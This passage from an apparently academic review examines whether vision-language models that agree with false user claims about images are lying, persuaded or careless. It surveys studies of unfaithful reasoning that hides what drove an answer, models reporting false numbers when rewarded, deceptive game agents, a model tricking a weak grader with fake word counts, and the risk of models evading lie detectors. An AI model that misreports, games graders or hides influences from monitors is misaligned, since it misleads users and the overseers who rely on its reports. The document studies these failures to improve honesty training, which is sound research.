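- uncertainty and reconsideration, where the user's remark, not the picture, prompts the doubt
- acknowledging the user's belief, where the model treats the belief as a reason to change its conclusion
- committing to an answer, where all the reasoning stays correct and only the final answer gives way

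### When the description of the picture changes

On the clocks, the description of the image changed first in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. On the stereotype questions, the reasoning usually began shifting toward the user's claim when the model acknowledged the user's belief (64% to 100%). The starting point varied on the pathology and mathematics questions. These shares are rough, because people and the judge often chose different categories for the same reasoning. Their agreement on the category was 0.28 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 to 0.92 on whether the reasoning had shifted at all.

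A changed description doesn't look much like a lie. Without pressure, the models read at most 17 of the 62 clocks correctly, and the wrong time was often the one a viewer would get by confusing the hour and minute hands. A model may have looked again, read the hands the other way round, and sincerely changed its mind. The same text could also appear if the model settled on the user's time first and then described the hands to fit, which would be a rationalisation.

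The pathology results need similar care. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in to the user in 96% of these cases when the user replied to its first answer, the highest rate in the study. But these were yes-or-no questions, and without pressure the model had answered only 94 of 150 correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, about half its guesses would be right, so its 56 wrong answers imply that about 56 of the 94 correct ones were lucky guesses. Giving those up would not contradict anything the model believed.

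### When the reasoning is right and the answer is wrong

Calling the model dishonest is more natural when its reasoning describes the picture correctly but its answer repeats the user's mistake. In the kitchen example, the model would write that it sees a fridge, a table and some cupboards but no dog, and then answer "Brown". Neither misperception nor persuasion easily explains this, because the model would have written that there was no dog after reading the user's claim and just before giving the false answer.

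Islam and colleagues found sound reasoning followed by the user's wrong answer in only 0.1% to 0.5% of each model's responses. These responses made up about 3% of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's answers that agreed with the user, and less than 1% for the other models.

The true figure is probably higher because of how the judges counted. Their instructions were to treat reasoning as having given way if it reached the right answer from the picture and then reversed without citing new visual evidence, or if it acknowledged the right answer and then reinterpreted the picture to suit the user. Such cases are therefore counted among the responses in which both reasoning and answer gave way, which made up 11% to 59% of the total. Islam and colleagues don't report how many of these cases there were.

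One of their experiments produces the pattern artificially. They took questions on which a model had agreed with the user under all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and let it write only the final answer. The picture and the user's claim stayed in place. On the mathematics questions, 79.2% of 144 wrong answers became right. On the pathology questions, only 31.4% of 102 did, so about 70 answers stayed wrong even though the model's own correct reasoning came right before them. Those answers aren't clearly lies, because the model hadn't written that reasoning in response to the user's claim and had probably written much of it to justify a guess.

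Islam and colleagues conclude from the mathematics result that the answer follows the reasoning. But the restored reasoning also contained the right answer, which the model may have copied. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Beyond What They Say*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 50 photographs of recoloured objects with misleading hints. The model was right 6% of the time after its own misled reasoning and 60% after its clean reasoning. When they gave it only its earlier answer, it was right 76% of the time. When they kept the clean reasoning but removed the answer, it was right 2% of the time. A supplied answer was clearly enough to produce the effect. The 2% figure doesn't show that visual reasoning is useless, because their editing left mostly generic remarks about strategy.

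### Contradictions with nobody to please

Reasoning can also contradict an answer when no user has made any claim. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed models black-and-white drawings with some of the pixels coloured in. They asked each model how much of an object must be a given colour for it to count as that colour, then asked what colour the object was. In one example, GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50% and noted that an apple was "predominantly white", but answered "red". It broke its own rule nearly 60% of the time for objects with a strongly expected colour. The 173 people who took the same test overestimated how much of each drawing was coloured, but otherwise kept to their rules.

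GPT-5-mini had no one to agree with, so the most likely cause is the association between apples and red. A similar association could explain why a model writes "no dog" and answers "Brown", since colour words usually follow questions about colour.

Mismatches occur in the other direction too. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, started models' reasoning with a false statement about the picture and let them continue. Open models often chose the right answer after reasoning that supported a wrong one. A true answer that the speaker believes is not a lie, so these cases suggest that a model's answer can contradict its reasoning for reasons unrelated to honesty. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the models' answers more accurate but their reasoning less consistent with those answers. Closed models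 were more consistent.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes "inconsistent" reasoning, in which the model argues for the right answer and then gives a wrong one, from rationalisations, in which it argues coherently for the wrong answer. Readers can spot inconsistent reasoning because it contradicts itself, but a good rationalisation has no visible flaw.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

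Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers have repeatedly found that it can be unfaithful. In text-only tests, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some models answered "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X, giving a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 0.04% in one production model to 13% in another.

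Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, cut off the reasoning of 18 models after each step and measured which answer the model then favoured. Many models favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and later steps mostly strengthened that preference. When the researchers added misleading text, models trained to reason mentioned it more often than others. But their long, fluent reasoning could still appear to rest on the picture when the misleading text had determined the answer. If a model changes its description of a clock when it agrees with a false claim, the new description could therefore be a result of the agreement instead of its cause.

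A model that mentions the user's claim in its reasoning isn't necessarily more likely to resist it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 coloured shapes, with marks on the image that pointed to a wrong answer. The model chose that answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases it didn't mention a hint in its reasoning. When they added a written hint, it chose the wrong answer 49 times but failed to mention a hint only 6 times. Among newer models, tested in small samples on different tasks, GPT-6 Luna followed the hints in 19 of 22 cases without mentioning them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 and mentioned them every time.

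If a model writes "the user says there is a dog, so I will give its colour", the reader can at least see why it agreed. Reasoning that doesn't mention the user's claim is harder to interpret. The model is concealing the claim's influence only if it represents that influence and leaves it out, and it may have no such representation.

### Paid to report the wrong number

The clearest comparison for agreement is a case where a false report serves a goal. Hasani Balyani (2026), in *Read, Then Shade*, told models they were advising a client who could not see a picture of a red circle above an axis numbered from 0 to 20. The model had to report one whole number, and the client would move to that number. In some runs, the model's simulated payment was highest if the client ended at the circle. In others, it was highest if the client ended three units to the left or right of the circle, depending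 on the scene.

Each scene came as an image, as a sentence giving the circle's position, and as both together. Hasani Balyani also asked each model for the position in a separate conversation that mentioned no payment. The counts below, out of 120 scenes, show how often the model reported exactly the false number that paid best.

| Model | Position read correctly when asked neutrally | False number reported, position given as text | False number reported, image only |
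|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 120 | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 120 | 87 |
| InternVL3-2B | 68% | 120 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63% | 19 | 6 |

Both Qwen models reported the true position in all 120 images when accuracy paid best, so misperception doesn't explain their false reports. Telling the models that the client wanted the true position made little difference. Three of the four models still gave the false number every time they received the position as text.

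The smaller Qwen model misreported less reliably with images than with text, but not because it was more honest. Of the 33 reports that didn't give the rewarded false number, 20 were true and 13 were wrong in some other way. When the model had to write its own reading of the position before its report, it read all 120 images correctly, but in 117 cases it then reported the rewarded false number in the same response.

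Even this may not be lying. Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent, and the models may have treated the payment sentence as an instruction. The smaller Qwen model gave the same false number for all 120 images when the prompt simply told it to shift the position by three, and again when the prompt gave the shift as an unpaid goal. Across five wordings of the same payment, it gave the false number for between 7 and 120 of the text scenes, which would be odd if it were pursuing the payment. The larger Qwen model gave the false number under every wording. The number also may not be a claim about the true position, since a client who moves wherever the adviser says could take "15" as a recommendation. That doubt shrinks when the prompt says that the client wants the true position.

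In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had vision-language agents play a three-dimensional version of *Among Us*, in which impostors try to pass as ordinary crew members. The impostors misled the others through both words and actions, and the actions contributed more to their wins. As with the payments, the researchers gave the agents the goal that their deception served.

MM-DeceptionBench, presented in *Debate with Images* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers a wider range of situations. The paper distinguishes deception from ordinary error by whether the model understood the image correctly. A deceptive model may hide an important fact, exaggerate what it can see or invent details. To detect this, several AI agents argue opposing sides of a case and must support their claims with visual evidence. The debate is meant to expose misleading answers that a single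 AI judge would miss.

In the kitchen example, an agent defending "Brown" would have to point to a dog and would fail. This failure would show that the answer was false, but a model that had mistaken a bag for a dog would lose the same debate. To call the answer deceptive, researchers would also need evidence of what the model had registered, such as its answer to a neutral question.

### How agreement compares

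Paid misreporting and agreement with a false image claim share less than their outputs suggest.

| Feature | Paid misreporting | Agreement with a false image claim |
|---|---|---|
| The falsehood serves a goal | Yes, one that the prompt supplies | Not shown; researchers infer a wish to please, or a habit from training |
| It changes with the payoff | Yes, clearly in three of four models | Not tested |
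| The model keeps to its story across turns | Not tested; the model made each report in a single exchange | Often not; many models openly reverse a correct first answer |
| The model gives the truth when asked again | Yes for both Qwen models, and for the smaller one even within the same response | Often, in a separate conversation |

Islam and colleagues found that models agreed less with an insistent user than with an indifferent one when the claim came in the same message as the question. Averaged over the five models, the agreement rate was 58% for the bare "The answer is ..." and 24% for "I am absolutely convinced the answer is ...". If models agreed in order to please, one might expect the reverse. A bare statement below a question doesn't sound like anybody's opinion, so a model could take it for part of the material supplied, and its agreement would then be misplaced trust with no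 goal behind it.

The reversals across turns are also unlike ordinary deception. When the user disputed a correct first answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's answer 51% of the time and Grok 4.2 Reasoning 11% of the time. A deceiver would usually avoid openly contradicting itself in front of its target. An open reversal looks more like the model was persuaded or deferred to the user, although a model could defer while still internally representing its first answer as correct.

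The remaining feature is giving the truth when asked again, and it is the only one that agreement has been shown to share. Wang and colleagues' models often denied that an absent object was present when asked directly, then accepted that it was when a loaded question assumed it. Some researchers would count a consistent switch of this kind as deception. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text-only model that names Intel as the maker of the first commercial microprocessor but names AMD whenever the user says they are loyal to AMD. They look for a systematic lean towards some hidden objective together with a contradiction of the model's own answer to a simpler question.

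The kitchen answer could show both signs and still be sincere, because a user who mentions the dog in a photograph may know something about the photograph, whereas a user's loyalty to AMD is no evidence about the history of microprocessors. Hasani Balyani's design suggests a better test, because the model is asked for the true value in the same response as the false report. Researchers could ask a model to give, in a single response, the dog's colour and a list of every animal it can see. If it answered "brown" but listed no animals, it would be hard to argue that the user had persuaded it there was a dog.

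Having the model write down what it sees before it answers would help to tell inattention from misreporting. GPT-5.1 became much more accurate when Lai and Huang told it to list the evidence from the image and the text before answering. But the smaller Qwen model's false reports became more exact when it wrote down the true position first. If a model answers "Brown" because it never checked for a dog, listing the animals first should make that answer rarer. If it is misreporting what it has seen, there is no reason to expect the list to change its answer.

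## What honesty training can and cannot correct

Training offers another way to test the five descriptions of the kitchen answer, because each one calls for a different remedy.

If the model is lying when it answers "Brown", it already believes that there is no dog, so developers only need to reward it for reporting what it believes, not make it better at reading pictures. If the user has changed the model's mind, rewarding sincerity won't help, because the model is already sincere. It has to learn not to accept claims that the picture doesn't support. A model with an unresolved conflict needs to make better use of the image and say when it is still unsure. If the model is indifferent to the truth, it has to learn to base its claims on the evidence. Developers could train it on pairs of pictures that differ only in whether there is a dog, and reward it only when it answers correctly for both.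 If the model asserts nothing, it is neither honest nor dishonest, so accuracy training is enough.

Rewarding "I don't see a dog" would probably reduce false answers in all five cases, so a reduction is only weak evidence that the model was being dishonest. The training's side effects are more informative, especially how the model responds when the user is right. It should still accept a good correction if it has learned to report its beliefs, but it won't if it has merely learned to ignore users.

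### Resisting wrong users and right ones

Li and colleagues tried three remedies on LLaVA-1.5, one of the most sycophantic models in their benchmark. The cheapest was an instruction telling the model that it was very confident and had the courage to stand up for what is right. They also tried fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and mixed 1,000 synthetic conversations into the model's ordinary training data. Finally, they used 10,000 conversations for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO minimises

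$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_{\text{pref}} \mid C)}{P_0(y_{\text{pref}} \mid C)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_{\text{rej}} \mid C)}{P_0(y_{\text{rej}} \mid C)}\right).$$

Here $C$ is the conversation, including the picture. $P$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, $P_0$ is the probability it assigned before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in this study). The loss depends only on how much probability the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one, and it falls as that gain grows. A model can therefore lower the loss by reporting what it believes, by changing what it believes, or by picking up a habit such as repeating its first answer.

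Both training methods used conversations with wrong users, whom the model should resist, and with right users, whose corrections it should accept.

Pi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on examples in which the answer was true whatever the user said. They compared this with their own method, reflective tuning, which trains the model to reason about the user's remark before answering. The table shows both studies. The last column gives the rate of accepting corrections minus the rate of giving in to wrong users, so a higher number means the model is better at telling right users from wrong ones.

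| Study, model and remedy | Gave in to a wrong user | Accepted a right user's correction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, LLaVA-1.5: none | 94.6% | 98.6% | 4.0 |
| Li, LLaVA-1.5: instruction | 86.8% | 88.2% | 1.4 |
| Li, LLaVA-1.5: fine-tuning | 25.4% | 42.1% | 16.7 |
| Li, LLaVA-1.5: DPO | 5.4% | 1.7% | −3.7 |
| Pi, Qwen2-VL-7B: none | 13.0% | 34.4% | 21.4 |
| Pi, Qwen2-VL-7B: fine-tuning | 0.6% | 6.2% | 5.6 |
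| Pi, Qwen2-VL-7B: reflective tuning | 3.5% | 28.9% | 25.4 |
| Pi, LLaVA-1.5: none | 19.3% | 41.7% | 22.4 |
| Pi, LLaVA-1.5: fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| Pi, LLaVA-1.5: reflective tuning | 6.6% | 25.2% | 18.6 |

The two studies used different questions and kinds of pressure, so their rates aren't comparable. Within each study, though, the methods that reduced sycophancy most also made models most resistant to valid corrections. After DPO, LLaVA-1.5 accepted only 1.7% of correct corrections, even though its training had also rewarded it for accepting them. Li and colleagues tried many other settings, but the model remained resistant.

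Pi and colleagues think that fine-tuning teaches a model the shortcut of favouring its original answer whatever the user says next. A model that does this agrees with fewer falsehoods, but it isn't more honest. If it has mistaken a brown bag for a dog, it will keep saying there is a dog even when the user corrects it.

Li's fine-tuned model is a partial exception. It accepted far fewer corrections than before, but it became better at telling whether the user was right. Even this improvement may only reflect the model's lower confidence in its wrong answers.

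The same trade-off appears across models with no special training. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, asked 13 models whether the behaviour in a picture was morally wrong and then disputed the verdict. Models that corrected more of their errors also abandoned more of their correct verdicts. One remedy that needed no training, making the model reason step by step from what is visible in the picture, cut the sycophancy rate on one dataset from 61.00% to 2.17%. But Rabby and colleagues count every change of verdict as sycophancy, including changes from wrong to right, so a rate of 2.17% means that the model hardly ever changed its verdict, right or wrong.

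If models underuse the image, making them use it more should help. Li and colleagues found that their trained models attended more to the image in the upper layers, and they reproduced this effect without training by amplifying that attention directly. In LLaVA-1.5, amplifying it in layers 16 to 32 raised accuracy from 84.7% to 88.3%. The rate at which the model gave in to wrong users fell from 94.6% to 64.4%, but the rate at which it accepted corrections also fell, from 98.6% to 67.0%. The difference between the two rates shrank from 4.0 points to 2.6, so the model had not become better at recognising when a user was right.

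### Reflecting before answering

Pi and colleagues' reflective tuning trains the model to describe the image, consider whether the user's remark is misleading or corrective, and then give its conclusion. GPT-4o-mini wrote the roughly 30,000 training examples.

Qwen2-VL-7B accepted 28.9% of corrections when trained with the middle stage, but only 10.2% when trained without it. Prompting the original model to go through the stages, without training it, raised the rate at which it gave in to wrong users from 13.0% to 35.1%. The method is also slow. Answering 1,200 questions took 7 minutes 39 seconds with the written reasoning and 2 minutes 9 seconds without it.

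The scores under different hints suggest that the tuned model ignores which answer the user favors. The right remedy for a model that users persuade too easily is to weigh what the user says against the picture. Pi and colleagues scored each model out of 2,200. Before tuning, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 2,024.7 when the user suggested the right answer and 1,260.6 when the user suggested a wrong one. After reflective tuning, it scored 1,877.4 with the right hint and 1,879.4 with a wrong one, both slightly above its score with no hint (1,827.4).

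If the model had been using what the user said, right hints should have helped it more than wrong ones. Many of its "accepted corrections" were therefore probably mistakes that it fixed by examining the picture more carefully, and would have fixed whatever the user suggested. That is still a good outcome, because in the kitchen we want a model that checks the picture for itself. But checking again does more to correct carelessness than to stop the model from believing users too easily, and it makes no use of what a user may really know, such as that the dark shape behind the door is a greyhound.

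None of these experiments uses a loaded question like the one about the kitchen, which gives the model no cue to check the claim. A model might therefore reflect carefully on open disagreements and still answer "Brown". The figurine examples in *Describe, Don't Ask* are a reason to think training can cover this case too.

### Two failures with black images

Hong and Quan, who tested models on black images, also tried to use preference training to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from inventing answers about them. Before training, the model invented an answer for 45.8% of black images. Each training pair marked the model's response to the real photograph as preferred over its response to the black image. After training on 3,087 pairs, the model invented an answer for 99.7% of black images. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly, from 72.1% to 71.1%.

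Hong and Quan attribute this to the model memorising the preferred text without learning to use the image. Their corrected figures suggest another explanation. They had chosen the training pairs with their old rule, which counted many refusals as invented answers. On their evaluation questions, that rule labelled 72.4% of this model's cases as sycophantic, although the model had refused to answer in 46.9% of all cases. If the training pairs had the same mix, about two thirds of the rejected answers were honest refusals, and the training would have taught the model *not* to admit that an image was black. In that case, the result shows only that preference training can remove honesty when the labels are wrong, not that it can't produce honesty.

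Their other attempt trained the model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning to its original invented answers. Overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points, to 61.4%. Accuracy rose by 24 points on complex questions but fell from 85.4% to 46.3% on questions about whether an object was present. Hong and Quan say the model had learned that "no" was the safer answer.

That can't be the whole explanation. They also paired questions with unrelated photographs that contained none of the objects mentioned, and these questions are the closest in the study to the kitchen question. The model treated the absent objects as present in 15.1% of these cases before the training and 49.2% after it. So the trained model denied more objects that were there and also accepted more that weren't, which means its answers depended less on what the pictures showed.

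The newer Qwen3-VL models rarely invent answers about black images (4.7% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter version and 1.1% for the 32-billion version). Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training is responsible, but they can't separate its effect from those of other changes between the generations. Size alone is unlikely to be the cause, because in both the Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 families the larger model was more likely to detect that the image was blank and answer anyway (48.0% against 34.3% for Llama). Some training method probably does correct this behaviour, but the evidence doesn't show which one, or whether it also helps with false claims about ordinary photographs.

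Developers can also withhold a model's doubtful answers instead of changing them. Hong and Quan ranked each model's answers by how strongly a blank image registered and how much the image affected the answer, then kept the top half. On average, accuracy was 4.7 points higher on the kept answers than on the full set. For Pixtral-12B, the model most likely to register a black image and answer anyway, it was 0.7 points lower. These results are roughly what one would expect if abstaining helps a model whose internal signals reveal its doubt but not one that is confidently wrong.

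### What remains after the agreement stops

If sycophantic agreement were a lie, honesty training should change what the model reports and leave its knowledge of the error intact. Pandey found something like this in text-only models. Preference training on 1,000 pairs of answers to trivia questions cut agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The internal signal that the user is wrong remained, and a probe trained to detect sycophancy detected false statements about as well as before. Its AUC changed by less than 0.026, within the 0.05 limit that Pandey had set in advance for no real change. A control model trained on neutral pairs showed almost no change either.

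A larger natural experiment gave a similar result. Meta produced Llama-3.3-70B by giving Llama-3.1-70B new post-training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% to 3.5%, but resisting wrong opinions and judging statements still shared 51 of their top 72 attention heads, down from 57.

Pandey describes such training as masking the circuit without removing it. Keeping the circuit is useful because a model needs to register an error to correct it. If training had erased the signal, the model could no longer tell whether a user was right, and it could become less sycophantic only by resisting users indiscriminately, as LLaVA-1.5 did after DPO.

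Pandey's other evidence for masking is that the error signal became easier to exploit. Removing the signal's direction from the hidden states raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older Llama and by 27 points in the newer one. The newer model had more corrections to lose, but the removal also undid a larger share of them, about 28% compared with about 17% in the older model. The newer model's corrections therefore depend more on the error signal. An honest model should show the same dependence, because its answers should get worse when it can no longer detect errors.

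Pandey's worry about fragility is still reasonable. Training may have reduced agreement with false claims only under the kinds of pressure in the training examples, and the models might still agree under other kinds. To find out, researchers would have to test the trained models on pressure that wasn't in those examples, such as loaded questions.

The signal also survives training that makes matters worse, so its survival alone doesn't show that training has worked. When developers turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr, agreement with wrong opinions became 3.6 times as common, yet the ranking of the heads hardly changed. The signal's survival also doesn't show that the original agreement was a lie. A model that was indifferent to the truth could have the same signal but make little use of it, and training could then connect the signal to the answer for the first time.

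### Admitting a false answer afterwards

Developers can also reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI in which a model answers as usual and then writes a confession. The confession lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer achieved it, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the model's reward for the original answer.

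The judge can make mistakes, and a model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually get more reward anyway. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it gets more reward on average by tricking the grader. Confessing to the trick is much easier than solving the task, because the model only has to point out what it did. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession gets more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

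One experiment on confessions used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts whose sentences had prescribed numbers of words, and it learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate until they were right nearly all the time.

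Barak and colleagues describe no tests with images. In such a test, a model might answer "Brown" and then confess that the picture shows no dog. A judge with access to the picture could check the confession, but three problems would remain.

Confessions work best for deliberate faults. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail to confess a mistake when it came from genuine confusion. A model that mistook a bag for a dog, or that believed the user's false claim, would therefore probably confess nothing. This limit is reasonable for a method that aims at honesty, but it leaves many false answers uncorrected.

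The confession might also omit the problem with the dog. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about what it is prompted to consider but miss other things. For the kitchen question, the model could list "state the dog's colour" as the objective and mark it as achieved.

An accurate confession wouldn't prove that the original answer was a lie. Writing the confession gives the model a reason to check the picture, perhaps for the first time. A model that had answered out of habit could then detect that there was no dog and admit it, even though it hadn't detected this when it first answered. The confessing model has access to the hidden states from its first answer, and Barak and colleagues hope that this makes its reports more accurate, but they haven't yet measured how much it helps.

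Rewarding a model for passing a lie detector is riskier, because the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest.

### When a developer calls it deception

Li and colleagues treat sycophancy as a kind of hallucination, but OpenAI treats a closely related failure, giving confident answers about images that aren't there, as deception. In its GPT-5 system card, a safety report published in August 2025, OpenAI defines deception as when a model's response "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". The suggested cause is that reinforcement learning rewards bluffs as well as real solutions when the grader can't tell them apart.

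To correct this, OpenAI gave the model tasks it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. Some tasks were missing something essential, such as the image a question was about. In one later test, OpenAI asked the model questions about scientific charts after deleting all the charts.

| Test | OpenAI o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers about removed images | 87% | 9% |
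| Deceptive answers when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable or ill-posed questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

These models are no longer current, but the comparison is still one of the clearest published signs that training can reduce invented answers about images. OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over the written reasoning from a large set of conversations resembling ordinary use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI has kept deception as a category in later reports. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, has separate sections for hallucinations and deception, and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) again estimates how often deceptive behaviour occurs in typical conversations.

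OpenAI's definition partly avoids having to decide what a model believes, because it compares the answer with the model's reasoning and actions. A model that answers a question about a deleted chart as if it had read the chart misrepresents what it did, whatever it believes about the data. The kitchen answer is harder to classify because the model did receive a picture, so "Brown" misrepresents its actions only if we take the answer to imply that it looked for a dog. The answer would misrepresent the model's reasoning if that reasoning noted that there was no dog, but Islam and colleagues found such open mismatches between reasoning and answer in at most 0.5% of responses. Most agreement with false claims about images would probably fall outside the definition.

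The last row of the table is also more similar to the kitchen example than the first row is. OpenAI used the questions in that row to test how models handle false premises, and the improvement was only nine points. A model can easily notice that an image has been deleted, but it has to search the whole kitchen image before it can detect and admit that there is no dog.

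## How far a model's agreement can be trusted

A user who hears "Brown" may just want to know whether there is a dog in the picture, not whether the model lied. To judge that, they need to know how often the model accepts such a claim when it is true and how often when it is false.

### What agreement adds

Suppose, with invented rates, that a model agrees with a user who mentions an object 95% of the time when the object is in the picture and 60% of the time when it isn't. The user starts out thinking that a dog is as likely as not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a dog after the model agrees is

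$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61.$$

Now suppose the user asks the same model neutrally whether there is a dog, and it says "yes" 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A "yes" then raises the probability of a dog from 50% to 90%. The model misses slightly more real dogs when asked neutrally, but a "yes" should change the user's belief more because the ratio of the two rates is 9 instead of about 1.6.

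Disagreement from this agreeable model is much stronger evidence than its agreement. With the same invented rates, a "no dog" answer lowers the probability of a dog from 50% to 11%. A user who was already 90% sure of the dog becomes only 93% sure when the model agrees, so they had nearly all of their final confidence before the model answered.

This calculation does not depend on what the model believes. If one model lies every time it agrees with a false claim and another never checks the claim, but both agree at the rates above, "Brown" is equally weak evidence from either.

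The hypothetical rates for agreement are close to some measured ones. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* tested Qwen3-VL-30B on questions about the colour, number, location or state of an object, using 120 photographs and edited copies with the object removed. The model answered correctly 96% of the time when the object was there and invented the requested detail 63% of the time when it wasn't. At those rates, an answer also raises an even chance that the object is there to about 61%. Most pictures are probably easier than the edited copies, because a scene with an object removed still looks like a place where the object belongs.

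### Speakers and instruments

Whether the model lied starts to matter when the user wants to rely on its other statements.

People trust speakers and instruments on different grounds. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, cites the standard view that a trustworthy speaker must be competent and sincere. When a student says that they come from Vermont, the listener assumes that the student knows this and means it. An instrument such as a gauge doesn't have to be sincere. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, describes the philosopher Ernest Sosa's view that people need a reason to rely on an instrument, which they get by using it repeatedly and finding it right. An article in The Conversation illustrates the difference with a gardener who loses prizewinning tulips. The gardener might feel betrayed if a friend forgot to water them, but only disappointed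 if a sprinkler broke.

If the model lied about the dog, it is willing to say what it believes is false, so the user can't assume it was sincere about the expiry date on the milk. If the model only goes wrong under leading questions, it is more like an instrument that misreads under certain conditions, and the user can avoid the error by asking neutral questions.

This contrast is slightly overstated, because users can also guard against a liar with one known motive. A model that lied only to please people would have no reason to lie to a user who hadn't revealed what they wanted to hear. But the user would have to know that the model had no other motive, and Hasani Balyani's models gave false numbers when a simulated payment rewarded doing so, even though there was no user to agree with. A liar's error rate in a test predicts its error rate in use only if its motives stay the same.

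Magnus doubts that either kind of trust suits a chatbot. It has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can't be sincere. It also has no settled error rate, because accuracy differs between systems, changes whenever developers adjust them, and depends on the topic and the wording. The lack of a settled error rate is a serious problem for treating a model as an instrument, but less so for a narrow task. A hospital could keep using one version of an open model with the same instructions and measure its errors on the hospital's own scans. This would give the hospital a usable error rate for that task, though not for others.

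Freiman also thinks neither category fits, because theories of instruments deal with fuel gauges and indicator lights, not sentences, while theories of testimony assume a human speaker with a moral character. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief. Mallory's fictionalism allows for "quasi-testimony", and *Grounding Without Corrective Control (2026)* argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. By contrast, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4) (2021)* summarises an argument by Billy Wheeler that some robots can testify, because people can place the relevant kind of trust in them.

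A more practical objection is that users treat fluent answers as testimony whatever philosophers advise. People may check or discount an AI system's claim that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but *The Inconsistency Critique (2026)* points out that they do the same with other people's claims, and that "calibrated trust is still trust in testimony". Magnus explains why relying on fluency is risky with chatbots. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, so style is a reasonable clue to a person's expertise, but a chatbot can produce the style without having the knowledge.

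The objection shows that telling users to think of the model as an instrument won't be enough, though it doesn't show that they are right to trust models in this way. Developers can build the neutral question into the software, for example by hiding the user's claim from the model while it describes the picture, as in Lai and Huang's two-call design.

### Asking before telling

Users can check whether a model is just agreeing with them by asking what is in the picture before they mention a dog. *THESIS-MoE (2026)* does not count agreement as sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer without hearing the user's belief. Once a user has stated the belief, they can't find out in the same conversation what the model would have said without it.

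*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model agrees more with a clinician who answers first. Seventy clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently. The model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases where the clinician went first, but in only 3% of 29 cases where the model went first. Part of this gap may be because clinicians who went second had seen the model's list and wanted to add to it. The clinicians' final scores were similar either way (82% and 85%, compared with 75% without AI), so the overlap did little measurable harm, but a model that repeats a clinician's diagnoses is a poor check on them.

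Phrasing a claim as a question also seems to help. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) gave three text models the same content as questions and as statements. Sycophancy scores were near zero for questions and higher for statements, especially confident ones. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. But the topics had no clear right answers, and the scores covered behaviours such as flattery and reluctance to disagree, so the results are only weak evidence about false answers. The remedy would also need to be adapted for the kitchen example, where the user's message is already a question. The software would have to turn "What colour is the dog?" into "Is there a dog?"

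If the user does state a view, its wording affects the model's answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 21 wordings on 14 text models, using about 42,000 factual questions. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. The wording "I am not very sure" swayed the models least, and users' claims to be experts had little effect.

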